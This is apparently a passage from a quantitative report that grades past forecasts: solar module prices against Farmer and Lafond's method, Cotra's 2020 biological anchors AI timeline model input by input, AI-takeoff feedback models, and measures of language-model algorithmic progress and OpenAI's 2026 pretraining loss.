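For 2025, twelve years ahead, the median forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about $0.25 in 2013 dollars. Their error formula gives a standard deviation of 0.82 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of 2.3. The 95% range is $0.05 to $1.23.

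ITRPV's average price at the end of 2025 was $0.09 a watt, or about $0.065 in 2013 dollars, since American consumer prices had risen by about 39% since 2013. The median forecast was too high by a factor of 3.8, or 1.34 in natural logarithms. That is 1.6 standard deviations, which puts the outcome at about the 5th percentile of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond had given roughly the same chance, 5%, that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

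The miss looks larger when measured in time. Prices fell by an average of 19% a year and reached $0.065 thirteen years earlier than the median forecast of 2038. The method's error bars allowed for an outcome this early, so the miss does not show that the method failed.

The error bars were wide partly because Farmer and Lafond used errors from dozens of other technologies. Their estimate of persistence from the solar data alone was only 0.05, which would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.63 and put the outcome below the 2nd percentile. Solar's own history made its future look more predictable than it was, and including the other technologies partly corrected for this.

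The 2025 price may also overstate how far the technology had progressed. ITRPV estimates that factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, while manufacturers shipped only 706. It attributes the steep fall in prices in 2024 to overcapacity and market conditions as well as better technology. Prices rose slightly in 2025 after China regulated the market. If a sustainable price were 50% higher than the 2025 price, it would fall at about the 13th percentile.

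The forecast's percentile also depends on the price data, and would be somewhat different if scored against European or American prices. ITRPV uses spot prices at the end of the year, while Farmer and Lafond used average prices from market research firms. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins their series to a benchmark for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onward.

Knowing in advance how much solar power the world would build would not have made the forecast accurate. Global solar capacity grew from about 140 gigawatts at the end of 2013 to 2,844 at the end of 2025, which is 4.3 doublings. Module costs had historically fallen by about 20% per doubling, so an experience curve that uses the actual installations gives $0.31, slightly worse than the simple time trend. ITRPV now fits a rate of 26% to the whole record from 1976 to 2025. Even that rate, which includes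 the recent price falls, gives $0.22.

### The record of agencies and experts

Many professional forecasts were much further off. pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023) describes a study of almost 3,000 projections for 2010 to 2020. On average they predicted that solar prices would fall by 2.6% a year, and the boldest predicted 6%. IRENA's figures for whole plants imply a fall of nearly 14% a year from 2010 to 2024. The table applies the projected rates to the 2013 module price, to compare them with the other methods:

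| Method, starting from $0.82 in 2013 | Price for 2025 (2013 dollars) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection, 2.6% a year | $0.60 | 9.2× |
| Boldest projection, 6% a year | $0.39 | 6.0× |
| Experience curve, 20% per doubling | $0.31 | 4.8× |
| Farmer and Lafond's median | $0.25 | 3.8× |

IRENA's own projection for whole systems was closer. In 2016 it estimated that the cost of large plants could fall by 57% between 2015 and 2025, or about 8% a year, according to PV Tech's *Balance of system costs key to further solar system cost reductions*. At the average rate of 2010 to 2024, costs would have fallen by 77% over ten years, so the projected cost would have been too high by a factor of about 1.8.

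Projections of solar installations also tended to be too low. In 1996 the World Bank expected China to have 0.5 gigawatts of solar power by 2020, according to CleanTechnica's *Clean Energy Growth Projections Soooooo Off Back in 2000* (2012), but China had 0.9 gigawatts by 2010. Short-range forecasts were more accurate. First-quarter forecasts by the energy research company BloombergNEF have averaged about 10% below actual installations, according to pv magazine.

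The best-known misses come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey discusses a chart that compares the agency's successive projections with actual installations. In the agency's New Policies Scenario, annual installations stayed near their current level. Each year the agency raised the starting point to match the new data but left the line almost flat, as if the latest growth had been a one-off jump. The scenario explored the effects of announced policies and was not strictly a forecast, though many readers used it as one.

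When something grows as fast as solar, a forecast of no growth is wrong very quickly. The world installed 114 gigawatts of solar in 2019 and, by ITRPV's count, 668 in 2025. A 2019 forecast that annual installations would stay constant would have been too low by a factor of almost six by 2025.

Errors in deployment and cost forecasts can also reinforce each other. Under an experience curve with a 20% learning rate, a model that underestimates cumulative installations by a factor of four overestimates module costs by 56%. This inflated cost makes solar power look less attractive, which lowers projected installations further. The two forecasts may appear to support each other when they share a mistake.

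Professional caution may also play a part. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% price fall in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room". But Farmer and Lafond's formula is not subject to that pressure, and its median was also too high. Much of the error probably came from a shared shock, since Chinese manufacturing, subsidies and falling prices affected every solar forecast.

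Official forecasts also did not always err in the same direction. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* traces the US Energy Information Administration's projections back to 1979. They were too optimistic at first, then far too pessimistic, and later moved back towards optimism as the agency changed its methods. A forecaster who had concluded from the early 1980s that solar projections were too optimistic would have adjusted those for the 2010s in the wrong direction.

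*Clean technology cost projections* notes that many of the solar panel and battery costs in energy models are still too high. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) argue that modellers should replace these figures with probabilistic forecasts based on past data, which give cheap renewable power a much higher probability.

### What one successful technology can show

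In solar power, the whole system improves more slowly than its fastest-improving component. The same applies to the cost of building a data centre, where the costs of chips, buildings and power equipment also add up, but not to effective compute.

The case gives much weaker evidence on whether composites are harder to forecast. The module forecast missed by a factor of 3.8 and IRENA's system projection by a factor of perhaps 1.8, but they covered different periods and used different methods. The system's costs also included the module's, so the two errors were not independent. A fair test would need forecasts of both a component and the whole system, made by the same method on the same date, for many technologies.

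One outcome is also weak evidence of whether Farmer and Lafond's error bars were the right width. If the true standard deviation were 50% larger than they estimated, a miss of this size would be only 1.4 times as likely. Telling the two possibilities apart would take dozens of separate forecasts.

Hindsight also affects which examples people study. Farmer and Lafond point out that nuclear and solar power appeared at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, when a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 solar modules were 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity had generally become two or three times more expensive. People study solar forecasts today because solar succeeded, and that success makes its forecasters look timid. Someone who studied only nuclear power would conclude that energy forecasters are too optimistic. In 1956,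 nobody had a cost history that could show which technology would become cheaper.

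## The 2020 biological anchors forecast, checked input by input

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Solar forecasters had decades of prices to extend, but transformative AI had no history. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the median date at 2050. Her forecasting model, usually called Bio Anchors, projects chips, spending and algorithms separately, so people can now check each input against several years of data.

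### How the model works

Cotra treated computing as the main obstacle. She first estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) a developer would need to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The human brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so she used it as a guide. There are several ways to count the computing that went into a brain, and Epoch AI's summary of the model lists the six that she used as "anchors":

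| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
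| Long horizon | The same network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight in the forecast to the three horizon anchors. She assumed that the model would do about as many operations per second of experience as a brain does, and that it would have the usual number of parameters (adjustable values) for a network of that speed. She then estimated how many training examples it would need from measurements of existing networks. The length of each example is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Multiplying the operations per second, the number of examples and the seconds per example gives the total computation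 needed for training. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

She then forecast how much computing a developer could afford. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collects the assumptions:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Epoch AI adds that it levels off after a millionfold improvement.
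- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. Spending can never exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

For each year, the model multiplies spending in dollars by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the compute requirement distribution that lies below this product. For 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five years of algorithmic progress at 1.3× a year make that equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the lowest part of the distribution lies below that amount. The model's final probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

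### The error in each input

The table converts Cotra's assumptions into yearly multiples and compares them with recent measurements. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 required spending to double about every six months, or grow 4× a year. Growing from there to $100 billion in 2040 requires only 1.36× a year. Errors are in natural logarithms, and a positive error means progress was faster than forecast. The last column assumes the measured rates continue.

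| Input | Forecast to 2025 | Forecast after 2025 | Measured | Yearly error to 2025 | Yearly error after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.32× | 1.32× | 1.49× | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spending on the largest run | 4× | 1.36× | 3.5× | −0.13 | 0.95 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3× | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Effective compute | 6.9× | 2.3× | 15.6× | 0.82 | 1.90 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

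Up to 2025, the errors in hardware and spending growth cancelled almost exactly. The forecast for the amount of computing was also fairly close. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and growth of 5× a year from there gives about 10²⁷ in 2025, 2.5 times Cotra's forecast.

Some of that accuracy was luck. Cotra found in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her starting value for computing per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. A newer chip gave 2.5 times as much computing per dollar, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had used, and developers were keeping their chips about 1.5 times as busy. Her $1 billion spending forecast, however, was too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. Her forecast was still much closer than that of the superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting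 records) in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes. Their median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which had already been exceeded by 2023.

Nothing offset the error in algorithms. Over five years it adds up to 4.2, so Cotra underestimated the gain by a factor of about 65. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 model called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.68× a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. This adjustment accounts for 0.26 of the yearly error. The other 0.58 came from the evidence itself, since progress on this one image task was slower than later estimates for frontier models. Cotra warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

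The largest error is also the hardest to measure. The forecast's yearly error was 0.14 if algorithms improved by 1.5× a year, the low end of Tadepalli's range, and 1.75 if they improved by 7.5×, the high end.

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also attributes the forecast's error mainly to algorithms. He compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6× a year with actual growth of 10.7×, using somewhat slower measured growth in computing than the table does. The natural logarithms of the two rates differ by 1.09, and algorithms account for 77% of that difference. He notes that the smaller errors were all in the same direction.

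Alexander considers Cotra's spending forecast close, which is true up to 2025. But she expected spending growth to slow sharply after that. If spending grows 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run will rise from $400 million in 2025 to $100 billion by about 2029, eleven years earlier than she forecast. If recent rates continue, spending will contribute slightly more to the forecast's error than algorithms will, and all three errors will be in the same direction. The errors in spending and algorithms may overlap, because developers use chips to test new methods.

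### Did the curves or the requirement matter more?

Nobody can check the requirement until someone builds transformative AI, but it is possible to see how much each half of the model affects the date. With steady growth, the number of years after 2025 is

ln(FLOP required ÷ effective FLOP available in 2025) ÷ yearly growth in logarithms

For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's curves leave a logarithmic gap of ln(3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 1.5 × 10²⁷) = 16.8 in 2025. Growth of 0.85 a year closes it in 20 years, in 2045. With the measured rates, developers had about 10²⁷ × 3⁵ = 2.4 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP in 2025. That reduces the gap to 11.7, which growth of 2.75 a year closes in 2029.

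| Anchor | Year reached at Cotra's rates | Year reached at measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2038 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2045 | 2029 |
| Long horizon | 2052 | 2031 |
| Evolution | 2063 | 2035 |

These dates ignore the limits on hardware and spending. The last two in the right-hand column are certainly too early, because at 3.5× a year a single run would cost more than $1 trillion by 2031.

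Correcting the curves moves the medium-horizon date 16 years earlier, from 2045 to 2029. Correcting only algorithms moves it to 2032 or 2033, and correcting only the growth of spending after 2025 moves it to 2034. Cotra would have had to lower the requirement by a factor of about 500,000 to reach 2029 through that change alone. So the curves account for most of the difference between her median and the much earlier dates many forecasters now give.

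The requirement had more effect on the width of her range. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 14 years apart at her growth rates but four years apart at the measured rates, because each tenfold increase takes ten months instead of nearly three years. Whether transformative AI needs 10³² or 10³⁷ FLOP therefore affects the forecast date much less now than it did in 2020.

The model treated each curve as a single path with no error bars. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made it overconfident. The example supports his objection, because raising algorithmic progress from 1.3× to 3× a year moves the medium-horizon date by about 12 years, nearly as much as switching between the short and long horizons. According to Alexander, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

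Hadshar's comparison gives more evidence that the curves matter. She put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model and left the requirement unchanged. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. Their halving time for algorithms, 1.6 years, was closer than Cotra's, but it didn't offset the slow growth in spending.

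### Cotra's revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040, mainly because she lowered her estimate of what transformative AI would require. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. A smaller model might be able to do this narrower job, and it might need less training on long tasks because code gives quick feedback. She lowered the estimate further by giving weight to a new anchor, roughly a language model scaled up to the size of a brain.

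The correction to FLOP per dollar came last on her list. It was a factor of nearly ten, which equals less than three years of growth at her rates.

She also called it a weakness that the original model extended each trend separately, even though profitable AI would attract more research money and AI systems could do some of the research themselves.

Her new median was ten years closer to current forecasts, but little of that shift came from correcting the input that now looks most wrong. A forecast that combines several inputs can improve even when its largest error is barely corrected, so a better final date is weak evidence that the inputs have improved.

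### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the method altogether. He argued that the amount of computing a brain does is a poor guide to the amount an AI needs, because AI would work differently and new methods would make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that most of this criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to train a very large model with methods like those of 2020. In its summary, Epoch AI calls this estimate a "soft upper bound" on the date, since another approach might work sooner.

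Yudkowsky made a similar argument for earlier dates. If current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. The arrival date is the earlier of two uncertain dates, so its average is earlier than the average of either one.

Alexander thinks that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has arrived. He says that AI has mostly kept improving through increases in effective compute, and that the rise of reasoning models in 2024 was too small a change to count. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disagrees. It cites estimates that GPT-5 used only a little more than twice the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the last. Much of the improvement came from letting the model compute for longer before answering. A commenter defends Cotra, arguing that this gave a one-time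 gain of about two years and soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Cotra's model had no curve for this source of progress, whether or not it was a new paradigm.

The same post objects to multiplying rough guesses. Moderate errors in random directions partly cancel, but this does not help when one guess is wildly wrong, as one was in Cotra's model.

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes Cotra's "ecumenical" approach to combining the anchors. She took a weighted average of their distributions, which keeps all of their spread. This is reasonable because the anchors are closer to competing theories, of which at most one is right. If they were separate measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning would give more weight to the precise ones and produce a narrower result.

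The evolution anchor attracted particular ridicule because nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for most of the computation in it. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that if a method can produce such an estimate, its other estimates deserve less trust too. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. His reply is convincing for the median but not for the tails, where an implausible anchor with 10% of the weight makes a large difference.

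A comment under the same post suggests another, less technical explanation for the error, which is that institutions tend to get reports whose conclusions do not shock them. If so, had Cotra used a higher estimate for algorithms, she might have chosen more cautious values elsewhere. She acknowledged a related pressure in 2022, writing that large changes of mind would make people think her earlier views less reasonable. We can't tell from one forecast whether this happened. But when several of a model's inputs are loosely known, its maker can adjust them until the answer looks sensible, and the resulting errors would not be independent.

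### Models in which AI speeds up its own inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his version, AI systems start doing useful work long before they can do everything. Some of that work is research on chips and algorithms, which brings the next systems sooner. Those systems can then do a larger share of the research. Investment also rises as AI becomes more valuable.

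Davidson's report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. At Cotra's post-2025 growth rates, that increase would take 11 years, compared with a median of three years in Davidson's simulations.

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with two changes. Faster growth in computing and algorithms by itself moved the forecast for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the computing requirement by a factor of 5,000, because AI could already do some research tasks, by itself moved the forecast to 2032. Together, the changes gave late 2028 as the central case and 2030 as the average across scenarios. The lower requirement contributed at least as much as the faster growth, although Alexander presents 2030 as the result of correcting the growth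 rates. The result for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was different, partly because Davidson's starting requirement was higher, at 10³⁶ FLOP.

Feedback also makes dates more uncertain. Suppose that a developer with a fixed supply of chips needs algorithms to become 1,000 times more efficient, and that efficiency now grows by somewhere between 2.5× and 3.5× a year. With constant growth, this takes between 5.5 and 7.5 years. Now suppose that each tenfold gain changes the growth rate itself. The time needed becomes

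(1 − e^(−kX)) ÷ (kg)

Here X is the natural logarithm of the required gain (6.9), g is the current growth rate, and k is how strongly progress speeds up later progress. If each tenfold gain makes growth 25% faster, k is 0.097, and the fast case takes 4.0 years. If ideas get harder to find and each tenfold gain makes growth 20% slower, k is −0.097, and the slow case takes 10.7 years. The gap between the fast and slow cases has widened from two years to almost seven.

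The example pairs fast growth with acceleration and slow growth with deceleration. Tadepalli's simulations of AI research, with computing and the number of human researchers held fixed, suggest that the two are linked in this way. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations overall, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Acceleration depends on whether doubling cumulative research more than doubles the supply of automated research. He estimates that it multiplies the supply by 2^1.07, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.45 to 2.52, so the exponent could be above or below 1. Efficiency progress, the input that most damaged Cotra's forecast, matters even more in a model with feedback. Its rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about acceleration, while all the other inputs together account for 24%.

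Sarma and colleagues note that influential models of this kind have had little independent testing, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has graded its own predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI that automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. At the observed pace, the scenario's period of rapid progress would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gives 2029 as his median for full automation of coding and expects superintelligence about a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland expects full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

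The 2025 predictions tested the part of the scenario in which people still did most of the research, so they provide little evidence about how strong the feedback is. That feedback produces the period of rapid progress and most of the disagreement about when that period will come.

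## Language-model pretraining: algorithms, computing and the 2026 acceleration

Algorithms caused the largest error in Cotra's forecast, and they are also the hardest input to measure. Chips have prices and specification sheets, but algorithmic efficiency doesn't, so researchers infer it by comparing models trained with different methods and amounts of computing. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published records of their pretraining loss, which depends on both algorithms and computing.

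### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Some estimates of algorithmic progress come from published models. Researchers work out how the models' performance depends on training computing, then attribute the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues did this for hundreds of language models and concluded that 2023 methods could match the performance of 2012 methods with about 1/22,000 of the computing. But newer models also tend to be larger, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from computing. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might lower the estimate about tenfold.

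Other estimates come from experiments in which researchers train models with an old method and a new one and measure how much computing each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C ÷ f(C), the efficiency gain at that scale is f(C).

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress give one yearly rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 6, 7½ or 8 months. These estimates are close, but because each is a single number, they provide little evidence about whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

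Scaling laws show when a single rate is justified. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to the computing used:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra computing reduces the rest. If a new method lowers a but leaves α alone, it saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. If it raises the exponent from α to β, the saving grows with scale:

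f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

With α = 0.07 and β = 0.10, f(C) grows as C^0.3, so the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. A forecaster then can't describe the method's value with one number, or say how fast algorithms are improving without also saying how fast training runs are growing.

### A few innovations account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much computing individual innovations save. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, and measured the extra computing needed to reach the same loss. The components included the way the network records word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of the innovations reduced the computing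 needed by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. At this small scale, the full set of improvements gave a 7.9× gain over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before Transformers arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, which is too high by a factor of 2.7. A forecast of algorithmic progress that multiplies the published gains of individual techniques could overestimate progress in the same way.

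Some innovations were impractical to test in this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplying in these gains brought the total to about 76×. Ho's figure of 22,000× is still 290 times larger.

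Scale explains most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformers to come within 3.4 of the minimum possible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5 of it. By contrast, the changes made to Transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of computing at every size tested.

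They identified one other gain that depends on scale, from a change in how developers divide computing between model size and data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra computing to train larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The gain from switching to this "Chinchilla" rule increases as training runs get very large.

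The table extends these results to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Computing saved | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's estimate, and better data, which the table leaves out, could explain some of the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20×, less than the 32× increase in transistor counts over a decade of doubling every two years.

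The 352× figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 budget. If the gain grows as C^0.3, a millionfold increase in computing multiplies it by 63. Lowering the exponent by a quarter gives 22, and raising it by a quarter gives 178. In the paper's own test, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the exponents changed by up to 25%, although the exact multipliers are sensitive to it. Researchers have also put far less work into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the LSTM curve may look worse than it would with better tuning. Nobody knows for certain which developers followed Kaplan's recommendation.

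The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year without changing the design, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs increases with scale. Yearly progress is zero when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over them stays at 2×. A forecaster who applies the 63% rate to a scaling law fitted to Transformers counts the same gain twice, because the Transformer curve already falls faster with scale than the LSTM curve.

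### When slower growth in computing also slows algorithms

Suppose a new architecture matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute at a budget of 10²² FLOP, and with a fortieth at 10²⁴ FLOP. As a developer's budget grows from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the measured algorithmic gain rises from 10× to 40×, even if nobody invents anything else.

| Yearly growth in the budget | Years to go from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Measured algorithmic progress |
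|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.9 | 1.62× a year |
| 2× | 6.6 | 1.23× a year |
| None | never | none |

If growth in computing slowed from 5× to 2× a year, a forecaster who treated algorithms as a separate curve would still expect them to improve 1.62× a year. After five years, the algorithm forecast would be too high by a factor of four, in addition to the error in the computing forecast.

Whitfill and colleagues' model also links algorithms to computing, but through the experiments researchers have enough computing to run. In the example above, by contrast, measured progress would slow even if researchers were as productive as ever. Both effects might operate at once, and each would make errors in the two curves positively correlated.

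Scale dependence can also hide important innovations. A method that saves 10% of the computing in a small test may look like dozens of others, even if it would save 90% in a run a million times larger. Researchers would learn its value only after someone paid for the larger run. Progress in algorithms could then appear sudden, coming soon after a large increase in computing, even though the idea was years old.

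### Data improvements in small models

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, but Patel and Han did. They found that data contributed 12.0× and model improvements 3.7× between 2019 and 2025, which makes data about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. They compared models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text favours whichever training collection most resembles that text. They also found that each year's recipe mostly did not need that year's data to work well. Treating data and recipe as separate effects with no interaction explained 88% of the variance in scores.

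The comparison starts in 2019 with the GPT-2 recipe, which already used a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers that supplies 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total. The remaining changes to models look small in both studies. Starting in 2012 would probably have given model design a much larger share.

The experiments also stop at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3 used. Results may differ at the frontier, partly because developers now train models on up to 100 times more text, for their size, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This makes a model cheaper to run, but it requires so much text that a developer who discards most of what is available has to repeat the rest many times, which works less well than using a larger, messier collection.

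Another reason is that a multiplier at a fixed amount of computing misses much of what model research achieves. Patel and Han point out that large runs tend to fail because training becomes unstable or the hardware runs out of memory. Many innovations mainly prevent such failures. They appear to add almost nothing to a small run that would have worked anyway, but they may determine whether a large run produces a usable model.

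### OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster

Loss curves show pretraining at the frontier more directly. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, the loss measure OpenAI used. As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, since e^(−0.91) = 0.40, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

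Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, and 0.76 for a 2026 model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain. METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

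Extending the 2022–2025 trend would have predicted that loss would fall by less than 0.02 between February and November 2026. At the new rate, it fell by about 0.12, a drop that would have taken until 2031 at the old rate. Extending the old rate from GPT-4 instead gives a loss of 0.83 for November 2026, well above the 0.76 that OpenAI had already reached.

How surprising this should have been depends on how one reads the earlier record. Most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, was little better than GPT-4. If the loss is assumed to be 0.99 at the end of 2022 and 0.91 at the end of each of the next three years, the average yearly fall is 0.027 and the volatility, here in units of loss, is 0.046. With these three past changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a forecast of 0.88 for the end of 2026, with a typical error of 0.053. The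 actual loss was 2.3 typical errors lower. With so little data, the formula implies a miss that large about once in seven forecasts.

This crude calculation suggests that the forecaster's mistake would have been to treat a sudden drop in loss followed by a long pause as a steady decline. Loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5. The rate since February 2026 is less than three times that average, although the average looks high because the calculation ends just after a burst of progress.

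### Delayed research and larger runs

gw considers the acceleration largely explicable from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more chips than its previous pretraining runs had used. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for one or more larger runs, since outsiders estimate that the largest take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that other explanations should have to beat it.

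An earlier forecast supports this account. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had used less training computing than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was focusing on reasoning. It calculated that the computing used for reasoning training, which follows pretraining, could not keep growing so quickly for much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to need much more computing than GPT-5 as new data centres opened. So a forecaster who followed OpenAI's chips and spending could have expected pretraining to speed up again, even though the loss trend did not indicate it. Epoch AI said a shortage of good data might prevent this.

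Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5. This is further evidence of catch-up, because it means part of the improvement in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier.

The scaling law supports the same conclusion. If effective compute grows at a steady rate g in natural logarithms, loss falls each year by about α × g × (loss − E), so a slope seven times as steep requires g to be seven times as large. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 12.5× a year before 2026, like the combined industry rate earlier in this report, it would have had to grow nearly 50-million-fold a year afterwards. Even METR's lowest ratio, four, would require 24,000-fold annual growth. It is much more plausible that OpenAI's pretraining had barely advanced before 2026. For example,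 if effective compute grew 100-fold a year during the catch-up, the earlier rate would have been only 1.9×.

This argument assumes that one scaling law describes all 13 models, but new data or a new architecture could change that law. It also can't show how much of the catch-up came from research and how much from computing. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs.

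### AI-assisted research and changes in data

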